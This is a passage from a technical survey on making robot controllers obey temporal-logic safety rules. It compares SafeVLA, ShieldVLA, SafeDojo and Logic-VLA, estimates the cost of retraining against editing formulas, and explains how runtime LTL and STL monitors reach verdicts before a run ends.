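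The controller could take the recent past as an extra input, but that input soon becomes unwieldy. Ikemoto and Ushio simulated a wheeled robot that had to visit each of two areas at least once in any 100 consecutive steps. The history came to 300 numbers, three coordinates for each of 100 steps. They replaced it with five numbers, the robot's three current coordinates and one progress flag per area. Each flag jumps to its maximum when the robot enters that area and then counts down. The controller learned to follow the rule with the flags but made no progress with the full history. The home robot would need a step counter, a flag for having docked and another for having entered the bedroom.

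For "always" rules like this one, Ikemoto and Ushio's reward uses only the sign of the robustness. At each step, the reward is about 0 if the last 100 states satisfy the inner condition and −1 if they don't. They derive this reward from the probability of satisfying the whole rule by replacing a minimum over time with a sum. As with the average cost in a CMDP, a higher average of that sum doesn't necessarily mean that more runs satisfy the rule.

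A robot also has a task to do, so someone has to decide how much a violation should count against it. Lagrangian training adjusts that weight automatically. For a CMDP with reward $r_t$, cost $c_t$ and budget $B$, it solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - B\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the controller and $\lambda$ acts as a price per unit of cost. The price rises while the average cost exceeds the budget and falls once it is below. Ikemoto and Ushio use the same scheme with a minimum for the rule's reward in place of a maximum for the cost. At first their robot hardly ever satisfied the rule, so the price climbed until the task barely counted. Training on the rule alone for the first 300,000 of 600,000 steps avoided this. For a second rule, which required the robot to reach one of the areas and stay there for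 49 steps, only the version with this head start learned to comply.

### A logical loss on generated sequences

Some controllers learn only from a fixed set of recordings. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) adds the rule to the imitation loss of such models. The method first converts the rule into a finite automaton, a small machine whose state records progress through the rule. The rule "reach a goal and never touch a bomb" needs only three states: under way, satisfied and failed.

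During training the model generates sequences, and a differentiable version of the automaton computes the probability that each one satisfies the rule. The logical loss $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the negative logarithm of the average of these probabilities, and the total loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{rule}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{imitation}}.$$

Drawing a discrete action would block the gradient, so the model generates softened samples that put nearly all their weight on one option.

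Ansarifard and colleagues tested two models on a small grid with bombs and goals. The Decision Transformer, which chooses actions to match a requested total reward, hit a bomb in every run without the logical loss. Adding the loss changed nothing up to $\alpha = 0.4$. At 0.6 the model avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached a goal in every run. The Trajectory Transformer, which also predicts states and rewards, improved much less. The share of its runs that avoided the bombs rose from 35% to 50%, and the share that also reached a goal rose from 1.8% to 4.7%. The researchers have no explanation for the difference. The jump from 0% to 100% may mean only that the Decision Transformer switched from one fixed route to another, which would be weak evidence of how it copes with a new layout.

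### SafeVLA and the cost that remains

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, brought Lagrangian training to VLAs. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitation in simulation, and put it in situations likely to provoke mistakes. Their simulator drew on 150,000 generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects. They concentrated on five kinds of hazard:

- narrow corners, where the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding;
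- blind spots, meaning obstacles that the robot has seen but that are now out of view;
- fragile objects crowded around the target;
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is on.

Touching a hot stove is always a violation, but a blind-spot collision is a violation only if the robot saw the obstacle earlier. The simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each step with a violation. When a violation depends on earlier steps, the simulator assigns the cost to the last step of the sequence that broke the rule, although the mistake may have been an earlier action.

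When Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm in one-room scenes without the hazards, the average cost on the navigation task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, and task success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks: finding an object in one of several rooms, picking up an object from a surface in front of the robot, and fetching, which combines the two. The main comparison is with FLaRe, the model that drove into the bedroom to find an alarm clock, which its developers fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for task success alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations.

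| Average cost per run | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, the starting model | 13.50 | 10.29 | 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 12.36 | 7.08 | 43.36 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 4.76 | 7.50 | 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.08 |

The headline result is an 83.58% reduction in cost. This matches the table if one adds up the three tasks, which gives 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA. Fetching accounts for more than two-thirds of FLaRe's total. On that task, reinforcement learning for success alone had tripled the starting model's cost while raising its success rate from 14% to 60.5%, so part of the reduction undoes a side effect of the earlier training. By the same sum, SafeVLA's cost is 73% below the starting model's and 66% below that of FLaRe with a fixed penalty, which is perhaps the fairest comparison, since both methods used the safety costs. (Another table in the paper gives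 SafeVLA's fetching cost as 8.98, which would make the headline figure 82%.)

Safety training didn't reduce task success, as SafeVLA's success rates were 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points above FLaRe's. Its highest cost in a single run was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. When Zhang and colleagues set tasks that were practically impossible, SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.20, against 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept bumping into things.

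Much of the remaining safety cost was within the limit set for training. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 per run for navigation, and SafeVLA's cost was 1.85. A 10% limit lowered the cost further but slightly reduced task success. The cost rose in new surroundings, from 8.98 to 15.34 for fetching when the colours in the scenes were changed. These figures are averages for hazards that the developers defined before training, and they don't show what share of runs had no violations.

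### ShieldVLA: can the robot still stay safe from here?

Lagrangian training weighs safety violations against reward at the same rate everywhere, whether the robot is in the middle of the kitchen or at the bedroom door. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) makes the strongest case so far for relying on training, and its method first estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state.

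Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. Leaving out discounting, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

the smallest margin along the run if the robot does its best from now on. Suppose the robot is 0.4 m from the bedroom and needs 0.6 m to stop. Its margin is still 0.4, but its value is −0.2, because even full braking takes it 0.2 m into the room.

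A second neural network, called a critic, learns this value for each pair of state and action. It does so from experience, without a dynamics model, using the fact that an action's value is the smaller of the present margin and the expected value of the best action at the next step:

$$Q(s,a) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

Each training update then depends on the critic's value for the controller's intended action. If that value is above a small threshold, the update optimizes only for task reward. Otherwise, it only shifts the action in whichever direction raises the value. This suits "never enter the bedroom", where safety means keeping a margin at every step, but as formulated it doesn't cover the charger deadline.

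Outside the simplest simulations, nobody can write the margin down as a function of a camera image, so an off-the-shelf vision-language model estimates it by rating each training image on points such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. These ratings are rough, and on difficult images from shortly before contact they correctly separated unsafe from safe in at most about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

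Tayal and Nambi compared the result with SafeVLA's method on five simulated benchmarks, with 200 test runs each. They count a run as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation, although their appendix describes success on the car benchmark as reaching the goal.

| Benchmark | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
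| Wheeled robot | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
| Robot arm | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every benchmark. The average gain in success is 0.13, as Tayal and Nambi report. They also report an average cost reduction of 57%, but in these numbers the five reductions average about 47% and the summed cost falls by 55%. By either calculation, training roughly halved the cost that remained under SafeVLA's method.

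Violations remain in all five benchmarks. Tayal and Nambi write that the car reached zero cost, but their results table gives 1.30. The share of runs with a violation is harder to determine, because a run that avoids every violation but misses the goal also counts as a failure. On the wheeled-robot benchmark, 54% of runs were clean successes, so at most 46% contained a violation. Each run lasted at most 400 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, so the average cost of 6.90 per run means that at least 1.7% of runs contained a violation.

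In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues reported that SafeVLA succeeded in 86.5% of navigation runs and 63.7% of fetching runs, whether or not a run included a violation. Under the stricter definition here, which counts only runs without a violation as successes, the rates are 59% and 34%. The costs in the two evaluations are nearly identical, which suggests that the evaluations are comparable. If they are, about a third of SafeVLA's successful navigation runs and nearly half of its successful fetches included a violation.

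On the wheeled robot, switching between reward and recovery did more to help the robot finish the task cleanly than to reduce cost. When Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used it as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80 and success fell from 54% to 33%. Replacing the image ratings with a plain collision signal cut the cost much further, to 2.80, but success fell to 31%.

Tayal and Nambi run the trained controller without a runtime shield and state that all their safety claims are empirical. They prove that repeated updates converge to the correct values when a table stores a separate value for every state and action, but the proof doesn't apply to a neural network that learns from limited data. The critic also can't learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states in regions the robot never visits during training, which is a problem when dangerous situations are rare.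 They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### Practising collisions in a video model

A controller usually has to collide with things during training to learn to avoid collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this training into a world model, here a video model that predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. The world model learns from 1,500 simulated runs per group of tasks, half of them with collisions. The controller then proposes 16 action sequences for the same starting image, and the world model predicts the images that would follow from each. One network rates task success from the predicted images. Another uses the world model's internal state and the proposed actions to predict the probability of contact at each step. Lagrangian training combines the two networks' outputs.

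The cost in *SafeDojo* is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in a sequence, and the limit is 0.2. The trained controller scored 0.101, well under the limit. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't show that the controller meets the original constraint on real violations, because both the video and the contact probabilities are predictions.

SafeDojo's main measure is the share of runs that complete the task without a collision. With obstacles placed as in training, this share was 39.0% for the starting model, 45.0% after SafeVLA's method and 53.25% after SafeDojo's. With obstacles in new places, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA's method shrank to about one run in 800 (49.62% against 49.50%). On a physical arm, SafeDojo's controller completed 70% of runs without a collision across five tasks, but the number of trials was small.

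SafeDojo's gain over SafeVLA's method came mostly from finishing more tasks. With the training placements, SafeDojo's controller completed 64.5% of its runs, compared with 54.25% for SafeVLA's method. For each method, about 17% of the completed runs included a collision.

### Rules that arrive after training

All these methods train a controller for rules fixed in advance, but a home robot's owner might declare another room off limits next week. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the STL formula an input to the model, alongside the camera images and the instruction. A small network converts the formula, represented as a graph of its operators, into tokens for the VLA. This network first learns what formulas mean by predicting the robustness of recorded flights.

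Wang and colleagues recorded simulated drone flights through warehouses and used an offline monitor to sort them by which formulas they satisfied. The model first learned to imitate flights that satisfied the formula it was given. It then trained on 13,494 pairs of flights with the same task and similar starting conditions, one satisfying the formula and the other violating it, which shifted its behaviour towards the satisfying flights.

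They report the share of runs that satisfy the formula. The base model, which never sees the formula, gives the starting point.

| Formulas in the test | Base model | Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% |

Task success fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. Much of the benefit remained without the special network. When Wang and colleagues wrote the formula into the instruction as text and trained the model in the same two stages, it satisfied 66.5% of the seen formulas and 70.1% of formulas with new numbers.

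Another experiment added a smooth version of robustness to the imitation loss. With the larger of the two weights tested, average robustness on seen formulas reached 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA. But only 78.8% of runs satisfied the formula, the worst run scored −5.79 compared with Logic-VLA's −1.62, and task success fell to 45.0%. The added term rewards extra margin even in runs that already comply, so a higher average need not mean fewer violations.

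The new formulas were fairly similar to the old ones, since they came from the same generator and every predicate set a limit on one of the drone's coordinates. "Never enter the bedroom" fits this format only if someone supplies the room's boundaries as numbers. Despite the similarity, the drone violated its formula in 18–25% of runs. Poor flying probably explains few of these failures, because the simulator updated the drone's position to follow the model's predictions.

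## What does it cost to retrain a large pre-trained controller for a new rule?

Logic-VLA accepts a new rule as an input formula, but most controllers need retraining to learn one. Kapoor and colleagues say retraining takes a lot of computing and data, and give this as one reason to enforce rules while the robot runs instead. The computing part of that claim is now weak, because adapting an existing model can cost as little as €20–30 in processor time. Collecting data from situations where the rule applies and testing the robot afterwards are still expensive.

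### Computing

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is the usual reference point. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that pre-training took 14 days on 64 A100 data-centre GPUs, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, took 5–15 hours on eight A100s for each new task.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it,

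$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and $r = 32$, this means training 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. For OpenVLA, LoRA trained 1.4% of the parameters, matched the performance of full fine-tuning and took 10–15 hours on one A100. Because $W_0$ doesn't change, deleting the correction restores the old model.

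LoRA can take longer than that. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) used it to adapt a successor of OpenVLA to a soft robot arm, and the 150,000 updates took about 56 hours on one A100 GPU.

*MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer robot model, released with its weights, code and training data. Pre-training took 90 hours on H100s, a faster GPU than the A100, and a second stage that added continuous movements took 36 hours. *FASTER* (2026) gives times for fine-tuning two existing models, π0.5 and X-VLA, on eight A800s.

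| Training run | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, pre-training | 64 A100s | 14 days | 21,500 |
| MolmoAct2, pre-training | 64 H100s | 90 hours | 5,760 |
| MolmoAct2, second stage | 64 H100s | 36 hours | 2,304 |
| MolmoAct2, fine-tuning | 32 or 64 H100s | 36 hours | 1,152 or 2,304 |
| π0.5, fine-tuning | 8 A800s | 1–2 days | 192–384 |
| X-VLA, fine-tuning | 8 A800s | 6–7 hours | 48–56 |
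| OpenVLA, full fine-tuning | 8 A100s | 5–15 hours | 40–120 |
| OpenVLA, LoRA | 1 A100 | 10–15 hours | 10–15 |

*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on training a language model mostly on A100s, assumes a price of €2 per GPU-hour. At that price, pre-training OpenVLA would cost €43,000, full fine-tuning €80–240 and LoRA €20–30. Smaller models cost even less. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, mentions a model with half a billion parameters that trains in eight hours on a single consumer GPU. It adds that such small models get their strongest results on simulation benchmarks, which test much less than real-world use does.

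Reinforcement learning needs far more practice runs. In *FLaRe*, Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned their model for 20 million steps on navigation tasks and 50 million on tasks that involve picking up objects. A fetching run lasts at most 600 steps, so 50 million steps are at least 83,000 runs. At one minute per run, a single physical robot would need 58 days nonstop, which is why this kind of training depends on a simulator. Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA on eight H100 GPUs, for 15 million steps on finding or picking up an object and 25 million on fetching.

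Adding a rule to a model that has already had this training can be much quicker. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues gave FLaRe a penalty of 0.5 per collision and trained it for another six hours. Collisions on the fetching task fell from 10.0 to 3.1 per run, while task success barely changed (66.9% before, 66.7% after). This is probably close to the best case, because the simulator already detected collisions and contained 150,000 houses. FLaRe also fine-tunes the model separately for each task, so a rule that applies to four tasks would take four rounds of this extra training.

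These figures exclude failed attempts. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues made four design choices to keep training stable, and when they removed any one of them, success on fetching fell to zero. Finding settings that work takes someone's time, which can easily cost more than the GPUs.

### Data and labels

Fine-tuning by imitation needs demonstrations. OpenVLA's developers used 10–150 per task, usually recorded by a person steering the robot. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) measured how the number affects OpenVLA's task success:

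| Demonstrations | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 61% | 72% | 79% | 84% | 86% |

Those demonstrations teach a task, but demonstrations for a rule must also show situations in which the rule changes what the robot should do. If the TV remote is in the kitchen, a run that avoids the bedroom looks the same with or without the rule, so the run teaches the model almost nothing about it. In useful runs, the remote is in the bedroom or there is a shortcut through the bedroom.

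Reinforcement learning replaces demonstrations with simulated runs, but it needs a way to detect violations in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues wrote a small program for each of their five hazards. The program for blind spots checks each collision against a list of objects the robot has already seen. The program for corners counts the reachable and unreachable map points around the robot, and reports a violation if the robot collides where few points are reachable. Both rely on object identities and an exact map from the simulator. On a physical robot, a person would have to label the runs, or sensors would have to supply the same information.

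Retraining therefore still requires stating the rule precisely. To generate labels automatically, someone has to write down when the rule counts as broken, much as they would in a temporal formula.

### Testing the model again

Fine-tuning changes weights that many behaviours share, so a developer has to retest old tasks and old rules as well as the new one. Checking the model on held-out recordings is not enough. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models: Experimental Insights from a Real-World UR5 Platform* (2026), OpenVLA's standard training script omits a validation step because its developers found that validation accuracy does not reliably predict task success. Simulation is a partial substitute, but Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

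The remaining work is running the robot, usually with a person watching. OpenVLA's fine-tuning experiments took 129 physical runs per method. The evaluations in *LAP* (2026), which presents a model meant to work on unfamiliar robots, took about 24 hours of supervised robot time. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports more than 800 physical experiments for a model whose LoRA training took about 300 GPU-hours.

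Testing a robot on 30 tasks with 20 runs per task takes 600 runs after each update, but 20 runs are too few to reliably detect rare violations of a task's rules. If all 20 are clean, they rule out only failure rates above 13.9% for that task, at 95% confidence.

### Forgetting

Retesting matters more because fine-tuning can damage the controller's existing abilities. The training loss measures only performance on the new data, so it doesn't penalize damage to abilities that those data don't exercise. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

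*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL only on robot data cut its score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the objects in an image, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random answers would score far higher, so the model may have lost the ability to answer questions properly rather than to recognise objects. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-answering data did not prevent the decline. *MAPS* (2025) cites several studies that trace robot models' difficulties with new tasks and surroundings to the same kind of forgetting.

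The strongest contrary evidence also comes from robot models. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on one simulated manipulation task after another, without data from earlier tasks. On two benchmarks, success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points, and on a third it rose by 2.4. Success on tasks outside the training sequence rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points.

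Hu, Shim and colleagues combined a large pre-trained model, LoRA and reinforcement learning on runs that the current model had just produced. Removing any one of the three significantly increased forgetting. The least demanding way to teach a new rule, LoRA on a few dozen demonstrations, lacks the reinforcement learning and so may cause more forgetting. LoRA does seem to help by itself. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls forgetting a central failure mode of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and reports that LoRA reduces it.

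All of these experiments measured task performance or question answering, not whether later fine-tuning weakens a robot's earlier safety training. The direct evidence on that question comes from language models. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. It analyses two remedies: keeping safety examples in the training mix and keeping the new weights close to the old ones. Both can limit how well the model learns the new task. The paper's own experiments used general instruction-following data as a stand-in for safety data, so they show how well a model retains trained responses, not how often it does harm.

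In the closest evidence from robots, FLaRe's training for task success alone tripled the starting model's safety cost on fetching. That model had no safety training, so the result shows only that training for a new objective can reduce whatever safe behavior a model happens to have. It would still be rash to assume that a robot trained on a twentieth rule will follow the other nineteen as well as before.

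### Twenty rules that change every month

Suppose a warehouse has 20 rules for its robot and revises all of them every month. If each rule needs a separate LoRA run, and each run takes 10–15 GPU-hours as OpenVLA's did, the 240 runs in a year would use 2,400–3,600 GPU-hours and cost €4,800–7,200. Training on all 20 rules together once a month would cost €240–360 a year if each run took the same time. Even if the larger dataset made each run ten times as long, the yearly cost would be at most €3,600.

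The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and edit the formulas that a separate program checks. Kapoor and colleagues' software needs an STL formula, the regions it refers to, a dynamics model and access to the scores the controller gives its actions. Their experiments use four kinds of rule: stay out of certain regions, stay inside the permitted ones, avoid one region until reaching another, and never return to a region after leaving it. Once a site has formulas like these, many revisions change only a number or a region's outline.

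People's time is the largest cost of both options. The following estimate for the first year assumes one hour to write and review each revised rule, 50 demonstrations per rule at two minutes each, and 200 test runs per rule at one minute each. It also assumes 200 hours to build the map and connect the checker to the robot, and ten hours a month to keep them working. These figures are illustrative guesses, except for the number of test runs, which was chosen because 200 runs without a violation statistically rule out violation rates above about 1.5%.

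| Hours of work in the first year | Retraining | Editing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing rules | 240 | 240 |
| Demonstrations | 400 | 0 |
| Building the map and connecting the checker | 0 | 200 |
| Upkeep | 0 | 120 |
| Test runs | 800 | 0–800 |
| Total | 1,440 | 560–1,360 |

How much editing the formula saves over retraining depends mostly on how many physical tests the site requires. If the site trusts its map, position estimates and dynamics model, it can try an edited formula on recorded traces and skip most of the physical runs. Editing saves almost nothing if the site requires 200 physical runs for every edited formula.

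Editing has a clearer advantage when only a few rules change. With two revisions a month, the site must still test all 20 rules after retraining, because the new weights could affect any of them. Under the same assumptions, retraining then takes 864 hours, while editing takes 344–424, depending on whether the site tests the two edited rules on the robot. An edited rule can still conflict with an old one, for instance if a new permitted area leaves out the charger, so the site would need to check for conflicts. For a single rule that never changes, retraining takes about six hours plus a check of the old tasks, far less than the 200 hours needed to set up the checker.

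Editing the rules takes little work only when the new rules use quantities the robot already measures. "Stay out of the loading bay after 6 pm" needs a region and a clock, but "Stay a metre away from wet floors" needs a wet-floor detector, which may require new images, labels, training and tests.

### Can one training run cover many rules?

One argument for retraining is that LoRA now takes little compute and that one training run can teach a model many rules, including some that nobody has written yet. Zhang and colleagues offer evidence for the last point. They used a language model to find five further kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways, and measured them without further training. The average safety cost per run for these behaviours was 0.53 for SafeVLA and 11.14 for FLaRe.

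But the new rules largely caught the same violations as the old ones. Depending on the new rule, the original five had already flagged between 95% and 100% of the violations it found. A robot that has learned not to bump into things will do well on "don't hit walls", but that is little evidence that it will stay out of a bedroom when the path to the door is clear.

Training a controller on many rules at once spreads the computation across them, and a controller that takes formulas as input, as Logic-VLA does, can avoid a new training run for each rule. Both approaches still need data from situations where the rules apply, and the trained controller still has to be tested. With either approach, the controller still violates the rules in some cases.

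For some models, neither retraining nor Kapoor and colleagues' method is possible. OpenVLA's developers could not fine-tune RT-2-X, a closed model they used for comparison, because its interface did not support fine-tuning. A closed model's interface may also not expose the action scores that masking needs, but a monitor can still check the model's traces.

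## How does a monitor reach a verdict before the run is over?

A monitor is most useful while the robot is moving and someone can still stop it. But a temporal formula is true or false of a whole trace, and in LTL the trace never ends. During a run, the monitor has received only the beginning of the trace, which could continue in many ways.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, base the monitor's verdict on every possible continuation of the run so far. A finite trace is a bad prefix if every infinite continuation violates the rule, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies it. The monitor reports "violated" on a bad prefix, "satisfied" on a good prefix and "undecided" otherwise.

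"Violated" and "satisfied" are final, because every extension of a bad prefix is bad, and likewise for good prefixes. A monitor that follows the definition exactly also reports each at the earliest step where the trace alone determines the verdict. If these were the only two verdicts, the monitor would have to choose one while the robot is still in the kitchen, and "satisfied" would be misleading because the robot could enter the bedroom a minute later.

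### A monitor with three states

Take the rule "do not enter region 2 before visiting region 1". In LTL it is $\neg r_2\ U\ r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ mean that the robot is in region 1 or region 2. To judge a growing trace, the monitor doesn't need to store it. It only needs to remember whether the robot has visited either region yet and, if so, which came first. That gives three states, and each new sample moves the monitor along one row of this table:

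| Current state | Robot in neither region | Robot in region 1 | Robot in region 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (start) | Undecided | Satisfied | Violated |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here are two runs:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | hall | region 1 | hall | region 2 |
| Verdict on A | undecided | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
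| Run B | hall | region 2 | hall | region 1 |
| Verdict on B | undecided | violated | violated | violated |

Both runs visit the same places, and only the order differs. If the regions overlap and the robot enters both in the same step, the verdict in the table is "satisfied". Under Yüksel and Aksaray's stricter "until", it would be "violated".

The formula is slightly stronger than the English sentence because "until" also requires the robot to visit region 1 eventually, so a robot that stays in the hall forever violates the formula but not the sentence. The exact translation is $(\neg r_2\ U\ r_1) \vee G\,\neg r_2$, but its monitor is the same three-state machine, because the two formulas differ only when the robot stays in the hall forever.

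For longer formulas, Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that derives the states automatically. It translates the formula and its negation into two automata that read infinite traces, then removes every state from which the automaton cannot accept any infinite trace. Both automata read the robot's trace in parallel. If the formula's automaton has no state left to move to, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton has no state left to move to, the verdict is "satisfied". In run B, the step into region 2 leaves the formula's automaton without a move. The paper's worked example, that a program must not start a second thread before it has finished initialising, has the same form as the region rule.

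In the worst case, the size of the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this rarely matters in practice. Bauer and colleagues ran the procedure on 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of real specifications, and for 54 of them the monitor had about as many states as the formula had symbols.

### Rules that no finite trace can decide

The other 43 formulas each produced a monitor with a single state, "undecided". A typical example is $G\,F\,p$, "always eventually $p$", which for a robot might mean "keep returning to the charger forever". A robot that has docked a thousand times could still satisfy the rule by docking every day from now on, or violate it by never docking again. Both outcomes are also possible for a robot that has never docked, so no finite trace carries any information about the verdict.

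Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace ugly if no finite continuation of it is good or bad. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, so a verdict always remains possible. An undecided trace is not necessarily ugly, as *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out with a formula of the same form as the region rule. A robot in the hall has an undecided trace, but its next step could produce a verdict.

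Some monitors can reach a verdict early in a run but not later. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the example $a \wedge X(G\,F\,b)$, where $X$ means "at the next step". For a robot, this could be "start on the charger, then keep returning to the hall". If the first sample shows the robot off the charger, the monitor reports a violation. Otherwise it will reach no verdict, however long the run lasts.

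Monitorability guarantees that a verdict stays possible, but the monitor may never reach one. It can find that "never enter the bedroom" has been violated but never that it has been satisfied, while "eventually reach the charger" can be satisfied but never violated. If the verdict stays "undecided" forever, the robot has obeyed the bedroom rule and broken the charger rule. Someone who sees "undecided" after an hour therefore has to know which kind of rule it refers to.

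Deadlines remove most of these problems. At every step, the rule $G\,F_{[0,500]}\,p$ requires the robot to be at the charger then or within the next 500 steps, so a monitor can report a violation as soon as it has seen 501 consecutive samples without a visit.

### The robustness values still possible

With STL, a monitor can compute the range of robustness still possible as well as one of three verdicts. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) defines an interval from the lowest to the highest robustness that any completion of the trace could produce. Whatever happens next, the rule is satisfied if the lower end is above zero and violated if the upper end is below zero. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

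The calculation follows the ordinary robustness rules, with intervals in place of numbers. A sample that has arrived contributes the interval $[v,v]$, where $v$ is its margin. A sample still to come contributes the interval from the lowest to the highest value its margin could take. Negation turns $[a,b]$ into $[-b,-a]$, and minima and maxima apply separately to the lower and upper ends.

The home robot had to come within 0.5 m of the charger and stay out of the bedroom during steps 0 to 4. After three samples, its charger margins are −2.5, −1.7 and −0.9. "Eventually" takes the largest value, so the charger part is at least −0.9, and later samples can't lower it. It is at most 0.5, because a distance can't be negative. The bedroom distances are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. "Always" takes the smallest value, so the bedroom part is at most 0.4 and has no lower limit if the room can be arbitrarily large.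 "And" takes the smaller value at each end, so the whole rule scores at most $\min(0.5,\,0.4) = 0.4$, with no lower limit. That interval includes zero, so the rule is undecided.

| After step | Charger part | Bedroom part | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 to 0.5 | at most 1.0 | at most 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.7 to 0.5 | at most 0.6 | at most 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.9 to 0.5 | at most 0.4 | at most 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.3 to 0.5 | at most 0.4 | at most 0.4 |
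| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The interval can only shrink, and at step 4 it narrows to 0.2, the robustness of the complete trace. If the robot had been 0.1 m inside the bedroom at step 3, the upper end would have dropped to −0.1, and the monitor would have reported the violation one step before the end. It could not have reported "satisfied" early, even if the robot had docked at step 1, because the robot could still have entered the bedroom until the last sample.

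Deshmukh and colleagues state that the recursion gives exactly the range of possible values, but the range it computes can be too wide when a formula uses the same signal twice. For example, the robustness of "at the charger or not at the charger" at a single future step is $|0.5-c|$, which is never negative. The recursion gives a lower end of −0.5 because it treats the two halves as if they could vary independently. The computed range is never too narrow, so this error can delay a verdict but can't make it wrong.

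The upper end of 0.5 for the charger part also assumes that the robot could jump straight onto the charger. A monitor has to forecast the robot's movement to rule out such endings, and the forecast can also let it warn of a violation before it happens.

For rules with no deadline, the intervals are often uninformative. The interval for "always eventually at the charger" covers the whole range of possible values at every step, which is the numerical version of an ugly prefix. Deshmukh and colleagues offer a shortcut for this formula that stores nothing and returns the margin of the newest sample. This treats the trace as if it ended now, so the result shows whether the robot is currently at the charger, but not whether it will keep going back.

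### Keeping up with the samples

The simplest online monitor would recompute the whole formula after every sample. Deshmukh and colleagues instead store intermediate results for each part of the formula and update only those that the new sample changes. They tested this on 1,775 simulated robot runs, using a rule that detects when the robot stays pressed against an obstacle for 5 seconds. Recomputing everything took about 12,000 seconds in total, while their method took 268 seconds.

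Most of the remaining work is finding the minima for "always" and the maxima for "eventually" over sliding windows. A naive monitor looks through all $w$ values in the window at each step. Lemire, in *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element*, describes a faster method based on a simple observation: once a smaller value arrives, an older and larger one can never again be the minimum, because it will leave the window first. For the minimum, the monitor keeps a queue of candidates and does the following with each new sample:

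1. Remove candidates from the back of the queue as long as they are larger than the new value.
2. Add the new value at the back.
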